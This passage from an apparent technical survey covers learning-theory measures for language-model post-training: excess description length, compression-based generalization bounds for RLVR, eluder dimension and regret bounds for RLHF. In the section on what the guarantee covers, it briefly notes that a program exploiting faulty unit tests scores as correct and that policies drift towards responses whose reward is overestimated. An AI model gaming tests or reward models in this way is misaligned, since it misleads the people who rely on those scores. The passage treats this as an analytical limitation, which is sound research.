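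The total length of these messages is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it. Part of this length is uncertainty that remains even after training. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. A developer can calculate it from the training log and a test set.

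A model might be trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with its loss starting at 1 bit and ending at 0.1. If the loss falls to its final value after five examples, EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, EDL is about 450 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the model needed very little information in the first, which suggests that it already had the ability. If the answers are random, each takes 1 bit to encode throughout training and the final loss on new questions is still 1 bit, so EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every training answer.

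A single answer can sometimes provide many bits of information. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A learner who observes "yes" knows the rule, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues use such a case to explain how one example can bring out an ability. The 10-bit gain is consistent with the limit of 1 bit per binary reward because that limit applies on average. "Yes" had a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the expected information from the question was only about 0.01 bits.

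*Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at ICML 2026, tests the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, eliciting it took a few bits from a single example. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had knowledge relevant to the task. The paper also uses EDL to predict when low-rank adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning.

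For a developer, the main drawback of EDL is that it is available only after training. It also changes with the learning rate and other settings, so comparisons need to hold these fixed. A model that is only learning to format its answers can improve as quickly early on as one that is revealing an ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

### Free directions around a trained model

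The local learning coefficient measures effective size from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) defines it as the exponent λ when the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², those settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so their volume shrinks like ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. Adding a second weight that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2, and each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers it.

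Singular learning theory, which studies models with many such free directions, connects λ to description length. When fewer directions matter, one can specify the weights less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested this connection on checkpoints of open language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with larger λ tended to be harder to compress. For compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

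Predicting how well fine-tuning will go is a harder test of the local learning coefficient. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes starting from the checkpoint with the lowest "downstream free energy", a quantity that combines the loss on the new task with the coefficient. A checkpoint has low free energy if many weight settings near it do well on the new task. Among checkpoints with equal loss on that task, the criterion favours the one with the lowest coefficient. Since the new task may be unknown in advance, the paper also defines a version that needs only pretraining data. The criterion could help a developer choose a starting checkpoint, but not decide how many prompts or comparisons to collect. For now, there is clearer evidence that the coefficient measures compressibility than that it predicts post-training results.

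### From a short description to a guarantee

The union bound with unequal shares turns a short description into a guarantee. An update h with share w(h) adds log(1/w(h)) to the bound. Before looking at the data, the developer fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible update, in which no string is the beginning of another. If the string for update h has K(h) bits, the shares w(h) = 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1, as the union bound requires. These shares are a practical form of the Solomonoff prior, which favours short descriptions. A compressed file of C bits also needs a marker for where it ends, which an extra 2 ln C covers, so log(1/w(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

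Bounds of this kind are called PAC-Bayes compression bounds. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones for language models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by pretraining models whose weights could change only within a small subspace. The bounds treated each document as one data point, and the compressed models wrote poor text. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents. Since there are far more tokens, the models needed much less compression, and the bounds were non-vacuous even for LLaMA2-70B. Finzi and colleagues tightened the bounds in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) by using the variance of the loss. Their analysis implies that larger models have a smaller generalization gap when training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

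All these bounds concern the prediction of existing text, where the model and the text determine the loss. In RLVR, the reward depends on a response that the model generates at random, and each model has its own distribution of responses. Zhu and colleagues handle this with the Gumbel-max trick. To choose the next token, they divide each candidate token's score by the sampling temperature, add random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and take the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the noise does not depend on the model, and the response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update h. Every model can therefore be compared on the same random draws, as the union bound requires.

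The proof then has three steps:

1. Take m prompts and suppose the expected reward of model h on each one were known exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of w(h) · δ/2, limits the gap between the average over these prompts and the average over all prompts to √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).
2. In practice, the expected rewards have to be estimated from n responses per prompt. There are mn responses in total, so the same argument gives a second term with mn in place of m. It is smaller by a factor of √n.
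3. Add the two terms and insert the limit on ln(1/w(h)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives for every update h at once

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

The penalty depends mostly on C/m, the number of bits in the update per training prompt. Zhu and colleagues used m = 456,285 mathematics questions and drew n = 64 responses per question. With δ = 0.05, an update of 6,000 bits has a penalty of 7.6 percentage points. An update 14,796 times larger, the average size ratio between their uncompressed and compressed models, would have a penalty of 920 points on a 100-point scale.

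Counting one bit per reward does not give a useful bound. Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment used 32 responses per problem, which allows up to 32 bits per problem. Even if a 320,000-bit description were available, the penalty would be above 3.

The 13-parameter update gets a much better bound. It takes up 208 bits, so with 64 responses to each of GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the formula gives a penalty of 11.6 points. If the model's training accuracy was also 91%, its accuracy on new problems would be at least about 79%. That would show an improvement over a base model that scores 76%, but not over one that scores 88%.

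### The bounds for RLVR

Zhu and colleagues train a model in three stages to make C small without losing too much accuracy. They first train a teacher, Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary rank-64 adapter, by RLVR. They then train a student with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the teacher through on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student's adapter has 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they round these numbers to five levels. The bound depends only on the final student's description, so the teacher's size does not affect it.

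The random matrices and the decompositions of the base model's weights are fixed in advance, so they don't count towards the description. The description consists of 3,984 choices among five levels, 80 bits for the values of the levels, and 4 bits for the number of levels, since the developers tried ten options. The mathematics adapter takes 7,726 bits, slightly less than a kilobyte, so the penalty is 8.6 points, not 7.6. The programming adapter takes only 3,426 bits, because more than 80% of its numbers fall on a single level near zero and compress well.

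Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the whole dataset. This adds √(ln(3/δ)/(2 · 4,096)), or 2.2 points. Applying their formula to the description lengths in their appendix gives the following penalties:

| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Compression penalty (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
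| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Text-to-SQL means translating a question into a database query. These totals agree with the reported bounds, which lie 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. These bounds are the first non-vacuous ones for reinforcement learning on a language model of this size. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter is more than 500 times the size that a penalty of about 10 points allows.

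Zhu and colleagues tested how much each stage contributes. Training the tiny adapter directly by RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15 points on average. Using a smaller base model, Qwen3.5-2B, with a rank-1 LoRA adapter did not help either, and the bound fell below that base model's own accuracy. Rounding the adapter to only two levels loses too much accuracy, but using many levels lengthens the description faster than it improves accuracy.

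The benefit of distillation complicates the explanation that small adapters work because rewards carry few bits. A teacher's token-by-token signal carries far more information than a reward, yet the tiny adapter learned better from it. Unlike in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from its own responses. Morris and colleagues caution that their supervised fine-tuning results might change if the model trained on its own outputs. The source of the training text may therefore matter as much as the number of bits in the signal.

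### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the compressed student but not the more accurate teacher, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to accept lower accuracy. Students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, and outside Text-to-SQL, distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The experiments also stop at 4 billion parameters. Larger models might need smaller updates, as Morris and colleagues found for Qwen2.5, but nobody has yet shown that the compression works as well for the largest models.

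New prompts must come from the same distribution as the training prompts. To cover any other distribution, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from it, and their theorem then reduces to an ordinary test on those examples. The base model must also be independent of the training prompts, because the code for updates starts from its weights. This independence is doubtful for public data. The mathematics questions come from NuminaMath, which was released in 2024, well before Qwen3.5, so pretraining may have included some of them. A private set of new questions would avoid this problem.

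The bound certifies the reward, so a program that passes faulty unit tests by exploiting them counts as correct in both the measured accuracy and the guarantee. With a learned reward model, the same theorem would bound the average score the reward model gives, but it would not show whether people prefer the responses.

The gains over the base model may partly reflect answer format. In Text-to-SQL, the model must put its final query between prescribed tags. The base model's accuracy is 4%, compared with 64% for the student, but a base model that often wrote correct queries without the tags would score close to zero. The limit of 4,096 tokens per response could similarly lower the score of a base model that writes long solutions.

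Results across domains fit this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues tested the mathematics student on general-knowledge questions, its guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's, the largest improvement for any pair of domains. Both domains require the final answer in the same kind of box. Text-to-SQL uses different tags, and no student trained in another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% there. Zhu and colleagues attribute the transfer from mathematics to broadly useful reasoning, which may well have contributed. Giving the base model a few examples in the required format, and counting its formatting errors separately, would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning. The guarantee is valid either way, but the gains of 9 to 51 points over the base model may not measure new ability.

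### Comparison with a held-out test

A developer can also hold out some prompts, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out prompts. These prompts had no influence on the model, so the calculation doesn't need a union bound over possible updates and the terms with C disappear. With 4,096 held-out questions and 64 responses each, the penalty is 2.4 points instead of the 10.9 for mathematics. About 200 held-out questions would be enough for a penalty of 10.9 points. The test also works for the teacher, or any other model, without compression. Even choosing the best of 1,000 models on the 4,096 questions would raise the penalty only to 4.0 points.

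In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the teacher and student together saw at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics questions. At least 94% of the questions were not used in the final training runs. Most of the 4,096 questions used to measure accuracy were therefore new to the model, so the measurement was already close to a held-out test. The compression bound remains valid, but it depends on the unused questions. If the dataset had contained only 25,600 questions, the penalty for the same update would have been 36 points.

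Unlike a test score, the bound explains why the update cannot contain a table of memorized answers. At 7,726 bits, the update has only 0.017 bits for each question. Limiting the size of the update also limits the gap, and a developer can calculate that limit before training starts. If the developer reserves 3 bits for each of the 3,984 numbers, the description can't exceed 12,036 bits, and the compression penalty for mathematics can't exceed 10.8 points, whatever happens during training.

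Bounds for prompt optimization need far less data because prompts can have much shorter descriptions. The short hate-speech prompt from *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* has a description of 25 bits. For a prompt of this length, the bound on the gap falls to 10 points with about 1,000 labelled examples, while the mathematics adapter needs about 340,000 questions. Description length is therefore most useful for small changes in wording when labels are scarce.

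Even there, a held-out test gives a tighter bound. With the 160 labelled comments in that study, the simple union-bound formula limits the gap to 25 points for the short prompt. Setting aside half of the comments as a test set would lower that limit to 14 points, but would leave only 80 for choosing the prompt.

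## Eluder dimension and its value for neural networks

The bounds discussed so far cover new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because training changes which responses the reward model scores. A reward model can fit every comparison collected so far and still be wrong about the responses the policy generates next. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of times a learner that fits all earlier feedback can still be wrong about the next input, in the worst case where an adversary chooses the inputs.

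### Definition

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the measure in 2013. Let F be a class of possible reward functions. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if any two functions f and f′ in F that satisfy

√(Σ (f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is ε-independent, which means that two functions nearly agree on everything seen so far but disagree at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it.

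In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Russo and Van Roy imagine an "eluder" who picks the inputs and tries to keep showing the learner poorly understood cases for as long as possible. They compare the eluder dimension to the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which none is a linear combination of earlier ones.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a variant in which one of the two functions is always the truth f*. A sequence counts if for each input xᵢ there is a function fᵢ in F with

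|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε².

The dimension is the greatest length over all choices of f* and all scales of at least ε. It is never larger than the original dimension, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the original.

Russo and Van Roy designed the eluder dimension to analyse optimistic exploration. An optimistic learner keeps every function that fits its data and picks the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. If the reward falls short of that prediction, the learner can discard some functions. A small eluder dimension limits how often large shortfalls can occur, and regret bounds for RLHF use this limit.

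### Threshold functions and the star number

Threshold functions show how the count works. On the inputs 1 to n, the function f_k is 0 below k and 1 from k onwards. For n = 4 there are five such functions:

| Input | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the true function is f₅, which is always 0, and the adversary asks about 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Before being asked about 3, the learner has seen two zeros. Both f₃ and f₅ fit them, but they disagree at 3. The same happens at every step, so the eluder dimension is n, the largest possible value with n inputs.

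The order of the questions matters a lot. If the adversary had started with input 4, the answer would have determined all the others. With n = 1,000, a learner that chooses its own questions can find the threshold by binary search in 10 steps. If the inputs arrive in random order and the correct answer is always 0, the learner is uncertain only when a new input is larger than all earlier ones. This happens 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 times on average, compared with 1,000 times for the adversary's order.

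The star number removes the role of order. Each fᵢ must agree with f* on all the other inputs in the sequence, not just the earlier ones. For thresholds it is 2. If the truth is f₃, then f₂ differs from it only at input 2, and f₄ only at input 3. A third input is impossible, because moving the threshold past a distant input also changes the nearer ones. (Li and colleagues also give the value 2 when the truth is always 0, but a direct count gives 1 in that case.)

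The star number comes from the theory of active learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled from a large unlabelled pool. Suppose an automatic grader could be wrong on at most one of 1,000 prompts, and that prompt could be any of them. Finding that the grader is right on one prompt doesn't show that it is right on the others, so ruling out an error requires checking all 1,000. A class with a star number of 1,000 contains a pattern like this.

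Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that the star number largely determines how many labels the best active learner needs in the worst case when labels contain little noise, but matters much less when they contain a lot. They also showed that almost every earlier complexity measure for active learning equals the star number under the least favourable distribution of inputs.

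For functions with yes-or-no values, Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the class contains no arbitrarily long star or threshold patterns. Their proof takes a long eluder sequence and checks, for every pair of positions i < k, whether fᵢ differs from the truth at the later input x_k. By Ramsey's theorem, a long enough sequence contains a long subsequence in which the answer is the same for every pair. This subsequence is a star pattern if the answer is always "no" and a threshold pattern if it is always "yes". The eluder dimension can still be exponentially larger than the length of the longest pattern of either kind.

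### Classes with known values

Li and colleagues collect the main results. In the table, R limits the length of the weight vector, and L and μ are the largest and smallest slopes of the function applied to the weighted sum.

| Class | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| N functions on m inputs | at most N − 1 and at most m |
| Linear functions of d features | order d · log(R/ε) |
| Generalized linear functions of d features | at most order d · (L/μ)² · log(RL/ε) |
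| Kernel classes | equivalent to the information gain |
| Parities of d bits | at most d |

The bound on the eluder dimension of a finite class grows with the number of functions, whereas the union bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. For a linear reward model on LLaMA's 4,096 features, with R = 10 and ε = 0.1, d · log(R/ε) is about 19,000. A kernel class replaces features with a measure of similarity between inputs, and its information gain is the most that a given number of noisy observations can reveal about the unknown function. A class does not have to be close to linear to have a small eluder dimension. Parities are an example. Each parity depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, and writing the parities on d bits as generalized linear functions would take at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features.

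The factor (L/μ)² can be very large for preference data. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero but only 0.000045 when two scores differ by 10, which makes the factor about 30 million. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that a closely related version of the measure must grow exponentially with the score limit S. With 4,096 features, however, their lower bound is only about 100 for S = 10 or S = 100, and it reaches about 60 billion for S = 1,000. The gap between the known upper and lower bounds is therefore enormous for realistic scores.

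Bakhtiari and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only functions whose expected loss is close to that of the true function. The dimension is then about d, up to logarithmic factors. For S = 10, "close" means an excess loss of less than about 4 in a million. The exponential factor also remains in their regret bound, but in a term that barely grows with the number of rounds. Many theorists make assumptions that remove the difficulty. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, for example, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) assume a known feature map and a slope that stays above a fixed positive number.

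### A single ReLU unit

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, ⟨θ,x⟩ + b), where ⟨θ,x⟩ is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is a standard building block of neural networks. Its slope is zero wherever the weighted sum plus b is negative, so the bound for generalized linear functions does not apply. Li and colleagues prove that for inputs of length at most 1 and weights with ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R²,

eluder dimension ≥ star number ≥ (R/4ε)^(d/2).

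For R = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 5^(d/2). It exceeds 9 million at d = 20 and has over 1,400 digits at d = 4,096.

The proof packs many units into the same space so that each responds to a different input:

1. Let the truth be the function that is always 0.
2. Choose vectors of length 1 so that the inner product of any two is at most 0.9.
3. For each chosen vector u, take the unit max(0, ½⟨u,x⟩ − 0.45). It outputs 0.05 at u and 0 at every other chosen vector. The vectors therefore form a star pattern at this scale.
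4. Keep adding vectors until no more fit. At that point, every direction has an inner product above 0.9 with some chosen vector, so small caps around the chosen vectors cover the whole sphere. In 20 dimensions, one cap covers about one 70-millionth of the sphere, so there must be at least 70 million vectors. The formula gives a slightly weaker bound.

By contrast, the logarithm of the same class's covering number is only in the tens of thousands in 4,096 dimensions, because the unit has just 4,097 parameters. A moderate number of random examples is enough to predict the unit's output on similar examples, but finding the one direction in which it responds is much harder. Any class of networks that can imitate such units has an eluder dimension at least as large as theirs.

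Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove a similar exponential bound. They also show that the difficulty comes from the learning problem itself, not from the measure. If the reward is a single ReLU unit that is zero almost everywhere, then in the worst case every algorithm needs a number of trials exponential in d to find a nearly optimal action, even without noise in the rewards.

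### When the dimension overstates the difficulty

In another example from Dong and colleagues, an easy problem becomes hard because of the functions the learner considers. The true reward is linear, so an algorithm for linear rewards would find the best action quickly. The learner instead considers all two-layer networks of width d, many of which are a linear function plus a bump of high predicted reward in some small region. The optimistic learner keeps trying these regions. Each failed attempt rules out only an exponentially small share of the possible bumps, so the search takes exponentially long.

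Instead of using optimism, their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model to the rewards and to the local slope and curvature of the reward function, then moves to the action the model predicts to be best. In a smoothed version of the problem, it reaches a local maximum after a polynomial number of trials, while the optimistic learner still fails to converge. The guarantee requires noise-free rewards, which human annotators do not provide, and a local maximum may be far from the best action. Still, the example shows that a huge eluder dimension can reflect how many trials one exploration strategy needs rather than how hard it is to improve a policy.

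*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which even optimism works well despite a large eluder dimension. The actions are points on a circle. On one half, the reward can be slightly positive or slightly negative at any of N points, so the eluder dimension is at least N. The other half contains the best action, and the reward there is linear. A learner can find the best action without learning the sign of the reward at each of the N points. The paper's alternative measure, the dissimilarity dimension, is at most 16 for any N. However, it still grows exponentially for ReLU units, so using it does not remove that difficulty.

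### Treating the network as linear

One way to avoid the exponential bounds is to argue that fine-tuning makes only small changes to the base model. For a small change v to the weights θ₀,

f(x; θ₀ + v) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), v⟩.

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends only on the base model and the input, so its entries are features that stay fixed during training. The network is then linear in v, and its eluder dimension is at most the number of trained parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If this linear approximation held for the 13-parameter TinyLoRA update, the dimension would be around 13. Full fine-tuning has billions of features, and the relevant quantity is the information gain of the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients.

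Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the kernel approximation on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as the approximation predicts when they phrased a task as predicting a missing word in a prompt. They focused mainly on low-data settings, such as a few dozen training examples, which are much closer to small classification problems than to reinforcement learning with tens of thousands of prompts. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also tests for kernel behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B, and notes that other researchers penalise weight changes to keep the linear approximation accurate. Developers therefore cannot assume that the linear approximation holds.

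Small departures from linearity can also add up. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) considers rewards that differ from a linear function of d features by at most ε. With features and weights of length at most 1, the learner is guaranteed to find an action within

2ε · (1 + √(3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²))))

of the best. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, this is 2.5, although the linear part of the reward can vary by at most 2. Even with ε = 0.001, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.5. A frozen-feature model can predict rewards accurately on average without giving a useful guarantee of this kind.

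### Low-rank logits

The outputs of language models also show evidence of linear structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a matrix with one row for each opening piece of text and one column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit, or unnormalized log-probability, for that token. If the matrix has rank d, d numbers per opening are enough to summarize how it affects everything that may follow.

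They measured this with up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. The i-th singular value, which shows how much the i-th dimension contributes, fell roughly like i^(−α). As the matrix grows, the rank needed for a fixed accuracy stays constant if α is above 1/2 and increases if α is below 1/2. The exponent was about 0.536 for the open model OLMo-7b and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training, so the structure develops during pretraining.

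An exponent just above 1/2 does not guarantee a small rank. If the power law continued indefinitely, capturing 90% of the sum of squared singular values would take about 40 trillion dimensions at α = 0.536, compared with about 57,000 at α = 0.6. But Golowich and colleagues also found that low-rank approximations predict next tokens increasingly well as the rank rises, and that the pattern is similar for matrices of different sizes. They could also generate coherent continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. These results are strong evidence of shared linear structure, though not of a specific small dimension.

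Rank is only indirectly connected to eluder dimension, because it describes a single model rather than a whole class of possible reward functions. Each function in a class could have low rank but use different features. Golowich and colleagues found that relationships between openings partly carry over from one model to another, which makes shared features more plausible. They also prove that models with low logit rank can be computationally hard to learn from samples alone.

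The low-rank approximation also holds only on average. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines approximate low rank over text drawn from the model and tests this version on OLMo2-1b. A small average error still allows large errors on rare text, which is the text an adversary would choose to make an eluder sequence long.

### Are worst-case inputs relevant?

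One can also object to the exponential bounds because real prompts do not come from an adversary. The threshold and ReLU examples both support this objection. In the threshold example, random inputs caused 7.5 surprises, while the adversary caused 1,000. In the ReLU example, a random direction in 20 dimensions activates a given unit in the proof only once in about 70 million draws, so a learner that always predicts 0 is almost never wrong.

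Some measures, such as the disagreement coefficient, take the distribution of inputs into account. This coefficient reflects how often functions close to the truth still disagree with it on typical inputs. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) restates a theorem that the eluder dimension and the square of the star number are both upper bounds on the disagreement coefficient. The coefficient can therefore be small even when the eluder dimension is huge, but whether it is small for a particular reward model depends on the data.

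This reply is more convincing for prompts than for responses. Users supply the prompts, but the training algorithm searches for responses with high predicted rewards, including responses whose rewards the model overestimates. The more the policy optimizes predicted reward, the more its responses resemble the adversarial inputs that the eluder dimension allows for. A KL penalty or a small number of samples limits the search, so the realistic case lies between random and adversarial inputs.

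No one appears to have published an estimate of an eluder-type quantity for a real language model. Estimating one directly would require searching over every sequence of inputs and every function in the class. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) define a transfer eluder dimension for verbal feedback and state that it cannot be estimated directly when the learner is a language model. Their algorithm beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, but it never uses the dimension, so these results do not test whether the dimension predicts anything.

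Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for an idealized reasoning problem with L steps and |S| options at each step. The values below omit constant factors.

| Feedback | Dimension | With L = 5 and \|S\| = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | \|S\| · L | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

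*Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the same framework to argue that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from pass-or-fail rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, the eluder dimension grows exponentially with the length of the response. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is sensible, but the calculation treats every combination of steps as equally worth trying. A base model that already solves a problem in 5% of its attempts needs 20 attempts on average to find a correct solution, however many combinations exist.

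## Eluder-dimension guarantees for learning from preferences

Theorists use the eluder dimension to bound regret, the total reward a learner loses while learning which responses are good. In the simplest setting, the policy receives a prompt in each of T rounds and generates one response, and an annotator or a program gives the response a noisy score. The true reward function belongs to a known class of N functions with values between 0 and 1. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces N.

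### Acting on the most optimistic reward function

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an optimistic algorithm for this setting. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
2. Keep every function in the class that stays close to r̂ on the responses already scored.
3. Give each response a bonus b(x,y), which is large where the remaining functions disagree about its reward.
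4. Generate the next response from a policy proportional to π_base(y|x) · exp(η(r̂(x,y) + b(x,y))).

Here η is 1/β, so a large η means a weak KL penalty. The bonus is B · U(x,y), capped at 1, with

U(x,y) = max |f(x,y) − f′(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ (f(xᵢ,yᵢ) − f′(xᵢ,yᵢ))²).

The maximum is over pairs of remaining functions, the sum is over the responses already scored, and λ is a small constant. U is large when two functions have similar values on every response scored so far but differ on the new one. B² is of order log(N·T/δ), which makes the bonus b large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, r̂ + b is at least the true reward everywhere.

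The eluder dimension d in these bounds is the largest possible sum of min(1, U²) over T rounds, where the maximum that defines U is taken over the whole class. This version sums the sizes of the surprises, whereas the original definition counts them.

Because r̂ + b exceeds the true reward by at most 2b, each round costs at most about twice the bonus of the chosen response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T bonuses is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares, and that sum is about B² · d. This gives the standard result:

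regret = O(√(T · d · log(N·T/δ))).

The average loss per round falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many scores.

The KL penalty improves this rate. A policy's shortfall, which is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, grows with the square of the error in the estimated reward when that error is small. Suppose the base model gives two equally good responses a probability of 1/2 each, and η = 1. If the learner overestimates the reward of one by 0.1, that response's probability rises to 0.525 and the shortfall is 0.00125. If the error is 0.2, the shortfall is 0.005, four times as large. Without the penalty, the learner would always choose the response with the higher estimate, and the shortfall could be as large as the error.

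Earlier analyses discarded the KL terms and therefore had to add up the bonuses. Zhao and colleagues keep these terms and add up the squared bonuses instead, which gives

regret = O(η · d · log(N·T/δ)).

The number of rounds now appears only inside a logarithm and in d, which also grows logarithmically for linear reward functions. Halving the average loss takes about twice as many scores.

### From scores to comparisons

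A comparison of two responses gives information only about the difference between their rewards, so the Bradley–Terry version of the theory defines U in terms of f(x,y₁) − f(x,y₂). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a logarithmic bound of the same form for such comparisons. It also extends the bound from the KL divergence to a broad family of penalties, with a constant that depends on the penalty.

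A learner can choose a function at random instead of adding a bonus, giving higher probability to functions that fit the comparisons better. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a √T bound for this approach in multi-step tasks with no KL penalty. Their bound depends on the Bellman eluder dimension, a version of the measure for predictions of future reward, and on a constant κ that is large when the preference curve is flat. They set κ to 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but the slope of that curve never exceeds 1/4, so κ must be at least 4. The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

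This exponential growth reflects a difficulty in collecting comparisons. If a weak response has a score of 0 and two better ones have scores of 5 and 6, the better ones beat the weak one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes well over a hundred times as many comparisons as comparing the two better responses directly, where the higher-scoring one wins 73% of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, therefore advise against always drawing the second response from the base model. Their algorithm periodically switches the source of the second response to the latest trained policy, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the score range. In their language-model experiments, it also beat other methods, both with and without deliberate exploration.

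Human preferences can also be circular. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. No set of scores reproduces this pattern, so there is no best answer in the usual sense. But a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Theorists call such a policy a von Neumann winner. For general preferences, they look for the equilibrium of a game between two policies, with a KL penalty on each for moving away from the base model.

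Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), show that learning from comparisons needs little new theory. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the annotators. The interface holds a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference response. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new response, there are two cases:

- If all plausible functions nearly agree on how much better the response is than the reference, the interface returns that difference, and nobody has to label anything.
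- Otherwise, annotators compare the two responses many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference and discards the functions that do not fit it.

The eluder dimension limits how often the second case can occur. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons is

d² / (α² · g²),

where α is the smallest slope of the preference curve and g is the error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of responses the model generates does not appear in this formula, so a training run could generate far more responses without needing more annotation.

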